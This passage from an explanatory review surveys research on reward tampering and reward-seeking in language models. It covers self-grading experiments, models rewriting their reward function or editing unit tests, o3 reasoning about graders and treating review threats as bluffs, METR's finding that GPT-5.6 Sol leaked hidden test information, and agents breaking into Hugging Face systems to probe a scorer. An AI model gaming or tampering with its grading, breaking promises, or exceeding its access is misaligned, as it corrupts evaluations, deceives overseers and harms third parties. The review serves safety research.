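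The effect was largest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. With self-grading, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and true score were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the true score by about 0.92 with self-grading. In the honest condition, where an inflated grade earned nothing, it still exceeded the true score by about 0.55, so more than half of the gap appeared without any incentive to tamper.

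Part of the gap also comes from the scoring method. The true score was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary rarely scores close to 1. If the honest models' true scores were similar to those in the control condition, their grades averaged about 0.75. In that case, control over the reward raised the grades by only about 0.2, and the rest of the difference between 0.55 and 0.92 comes from lower true scores.

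The low true scores also don't show that the models gave up on summarizing in order to tamper. In the self-grade condition, the reward didn't depend on the answers, so training couldn't improve them. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades and still got about 75% of the answers right.

The agent could tamper on every round, did so, and earned reward for it, so this experiment is close to the known environment in which tampering takes no time to set up. It provides little evidence about whether the models were seeking reward, because REINFORCE would make high grades more likely even in a model with no concept of reward.

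### Tampering in a setting withheld from training

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether training can make an agent tamper without ever rewarding it for tampering, the question on which Pope and Gray disagreed. They trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then placed them in one withheld from training, where the models could rewrite their own reward function. Some of the models did so, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments. This happened less than 1% of the time. Retraining the models not to game the earlier environments didn't eliminate it, and neither did training them to be harmless.

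The models couldn't rewrite their reward during training, so the experiment comes closest to a capacity-limited policy that reaches states where it can tamper for the first time. Training had never rewarded the models for tampering. The behavior generalized from gaming, an exception Sourbut allowed for when he said that sampled gradients can't reinforce an untried action.

A rate below 1% is low for a model that is no longer learning, but it matters more if training continues. Suppose the rate were 0.1% and later training included 10,000 episodes in which the model could rewrite its reward. The model would rewrite its reward about ten times, and the algorithm would reinforce that behavior each time. The model would then have found the override without random exploration.

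The review's main objection is that the curriculum was artificial. According to the review, the experiment is good evidence that models *can* generalize from gaming to tampering, but it does not show whether they would after ordinary training.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to this objection. According to the summary in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), it found that rewarding a model for behavior its developers didn't intend can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning misbehavior in situations unlike those in training. The rewarded behavior was reward hacking, a term that covers both gaming and tampering, so the result is more about how misbehavior spreads in general than about how an agent comes to seize its reward.

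Inoculation prompting partly prevents the spread by reducing the conflict between what developers ask for and what they reward. If the model can earn the same reward with less harm to its later behavior, the harm must depend on how the model interprets what it was rewarded for as well as on the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues caution that the technique can still lead to undesirable generalization.

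Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, ran some of Anthropic's evaluations on versions of the company's o3 model saved during its training and found no misaligned behavior. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. Successful reward hacking had remained very rare during that part of o3's training, so the model had little of the experience that caused the problem in Anthropic's study.

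### Testing whether a model seeks its grader's approval

A model can earn high reward without seeking it. As long as the grader rewards helpful code, a model that tries to help its user and one that tries to satisfy the grader will write the same code. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguish these two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on about 9,200 synthetic documents each, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how a model responds, so the model has no behavior to imitate. They must describe both sets of preferences because a model trained only on documents about the grader may infer that users want the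 same thing.

Højmark and colleagues call the model reward-seeking if each of the two copies then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers. This is a weaker condition than being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a model can use single quotation marks to match a grader's preference and still do its whole task.

The researchers first checked the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained each copy to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a copy had been trained to please. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already favored the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing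 two versions of a model than for determining whom a single model favors.

They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. The models' preference for the grader's style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and leadership, the results changed much less. Of the four main evaluations, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

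In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then needs that tool to finish its task. The documents state either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
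| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. So learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises to well below where it started. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty caused this drop, whatever the documents said about the grader.

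Breaking the promise isn't tampering. The model leaves its grader alone and does what it believes the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had tampered with their reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks in which small programs called unit tests checked the answers. Both models learned to edit the test files. Since the tests determined the reward, editing them was tampering with the reward program, and the models earned reward for it throughout training.

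The two models also became more sensitive to what graders prefer. On the choice between two ways of building a list, the average difference in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so the training had changed something more general than a trick with files. Gray's argument predicts this for a policy in which one parameter determines how hard the agent tries to get reward. But the much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 shows that the same kind of training doesn't always have a large effect. The experiment didn't test whether either model would tamper with other kinds of reward process.

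### Thinking about reward without getting more of it

The increase in o3's sensitivity matches what the model wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common during o3's training on capabilities, even in an evaluation where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed was in its environment. Metagaming has risen similarly in more recent OpenAI training runs.

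Yet successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training over the same period. In one evaluation, the model could give a safety board false answers about its attitude to power. The rate of misaligned actions in that evaluation fluctuated but showed no clear overall change. So a model can think more about reward without getting more of it by hacking, just as Africa and Ting's models could get high reward without thinking about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from the chain of thought why the model took the misaligned actions.

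Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in one scenario than in another. When the model had to say whether it had finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In a scenario about falsifying safety logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the model in the second scenario had come to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about grading.

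According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found representations related to grading inside Claude Fable 5, which is evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. When Anthropic changed the model's internal activity to counteract these representations, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model had been getting some of its reward by keeping track of the grader.

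A 2026 forum post, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, describes a simpler choice, in which a model is instructed to give one kind of number but sees a hint that another kind will get the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released version of o3. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

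This looks more like the choice in Turner's definition, since the model gives up what it was asked to do. But it is unclear whether the model values reward for its own sake or seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that a model with such a hidden aim wouldn't exploit an obvious hint, because that would reveal its misalignment. One of the researchers who had studied o3's reasoning replied that its training up to then had put little pressure on it to look aligned, so it had no reason to think that being caught would lead to anything bad for it. The researcher thought nobody could yet tell which of the two motives o3 had. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish them either, because a model with either motive does what it thinks the grader rewards.

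### Cheating in evaluations of recent models

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. In both cases the model learned about the scoring without changing it, so these are examples of gaming.

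The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure because the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when the cheating attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

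METR warns that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats. Its tests took place after training, so they can't show whether the model had earned reward for such exploits during training. The model may have carried over a habit that training reinforced, or worked out the exploits when it saw the tasks.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that they examined the reasons the agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack. The most common reason was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked in order to trick or tamper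 with it. Other agents sought solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

These reasons include an intention to interfere with the scoring itself, which was absent from GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits in June. Such interference would be reward tampering if the score had served as the agents' reward, but a score in an evaluation need not be used for training. An interest in the scorer also doesn't show that the agents valued a high score for its own sake, because an agent that wants its work to count as finished has the same reason to find out who or what decides that.

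The investigators' data came almost entirely from July 7 to 13. OpenAI has said that its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. The investigation didn't cover that earlier communication, so the investigators couldn't establish whether earlier training had rewarded the behavior. Most of the activity came from an internal model, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of it.

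### What models have read about reward

The experiments differ most in what the agents could do during training.

| Agents | Could they tamper in training? | Did tampering earn reward there? | Closest idealization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents in REALab | Yes, and they did | Yes | Optimal policy of a known environment |
| Decoupled approval agents | Yes | Not on average, if the corruption ignores the question asked | Optimal policy, with ratings in place of reward |
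| Self-grading models | Yes, on every round | Yes | Optimal policy of a known environment |
| Models trained on a curriculum of gaming | Not by rewriting their reward function | No, but milder exploits did | Capacity-limited policy |
| Models that edited unit tests | Yes, and they did | Yes | Optimal policy on the training tasks, capacity-limited policy elsewhere |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Unclear, but successful reward hacking was very rare | Unclear | Capacity-limited policy |
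| Agents in METR's two reports | Unclear | Unclear | Capacity-limited policy, with unknown training |

None of these agents is close to Bayes-optimal. The agents in the July incident made an effort to find out how their score was produced, as Cohen and colleagues predict a Bayes-optimal agent would. But nobody has shown that they weighed the value of that information against what it would take to get it.

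Language models also complicate the third idealization, because they may have read about graders and reward hacking before any reinforcement learning. If such a model later tampers in a setting withheld from reinforcement learning, it may be generalizing from milder exploits or applying something it has read. The July agents, for example, had read a paper about the evaluation and wrongly concluded from it that the scorer would reject answers obviously obtained by cheating, which gave them a reason to be interested in the scorer.

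Højmark and colleagues' experiment shows that text about what graders reward can change a model's behavior considerably, even if the text contains no examples of a model acting on that information. However, they designed their documents to have a strong effect. They left out two standard steps that stop a model from bringing up new facts where they aren't relevant, and they trained each copy of the model on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) about a single conflict. Ordinary pretraining text about reward hacking is more varied and makes up a much smaller share of the training data. Some of it presents hacking as a failure to avoid. Such text could therefore have a weaker effect, or even make tampering less likely.

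To measure that effect, researchers would have to pretrain one model with such text and one without it, then give both the same reinforcement learning. Comparing o3's checkpoints can't replace this test, because they all share the same pretraining. The comparison does show that a text's effect depends on the training that came before it, since documents on the same conflict produced a difference of 16 points at the early checkpoint and 78 at the late one. Normal training reverses the order, because models train on most of their text before any reinforcement learning, and order made a difference in Brown and Young's mazes.
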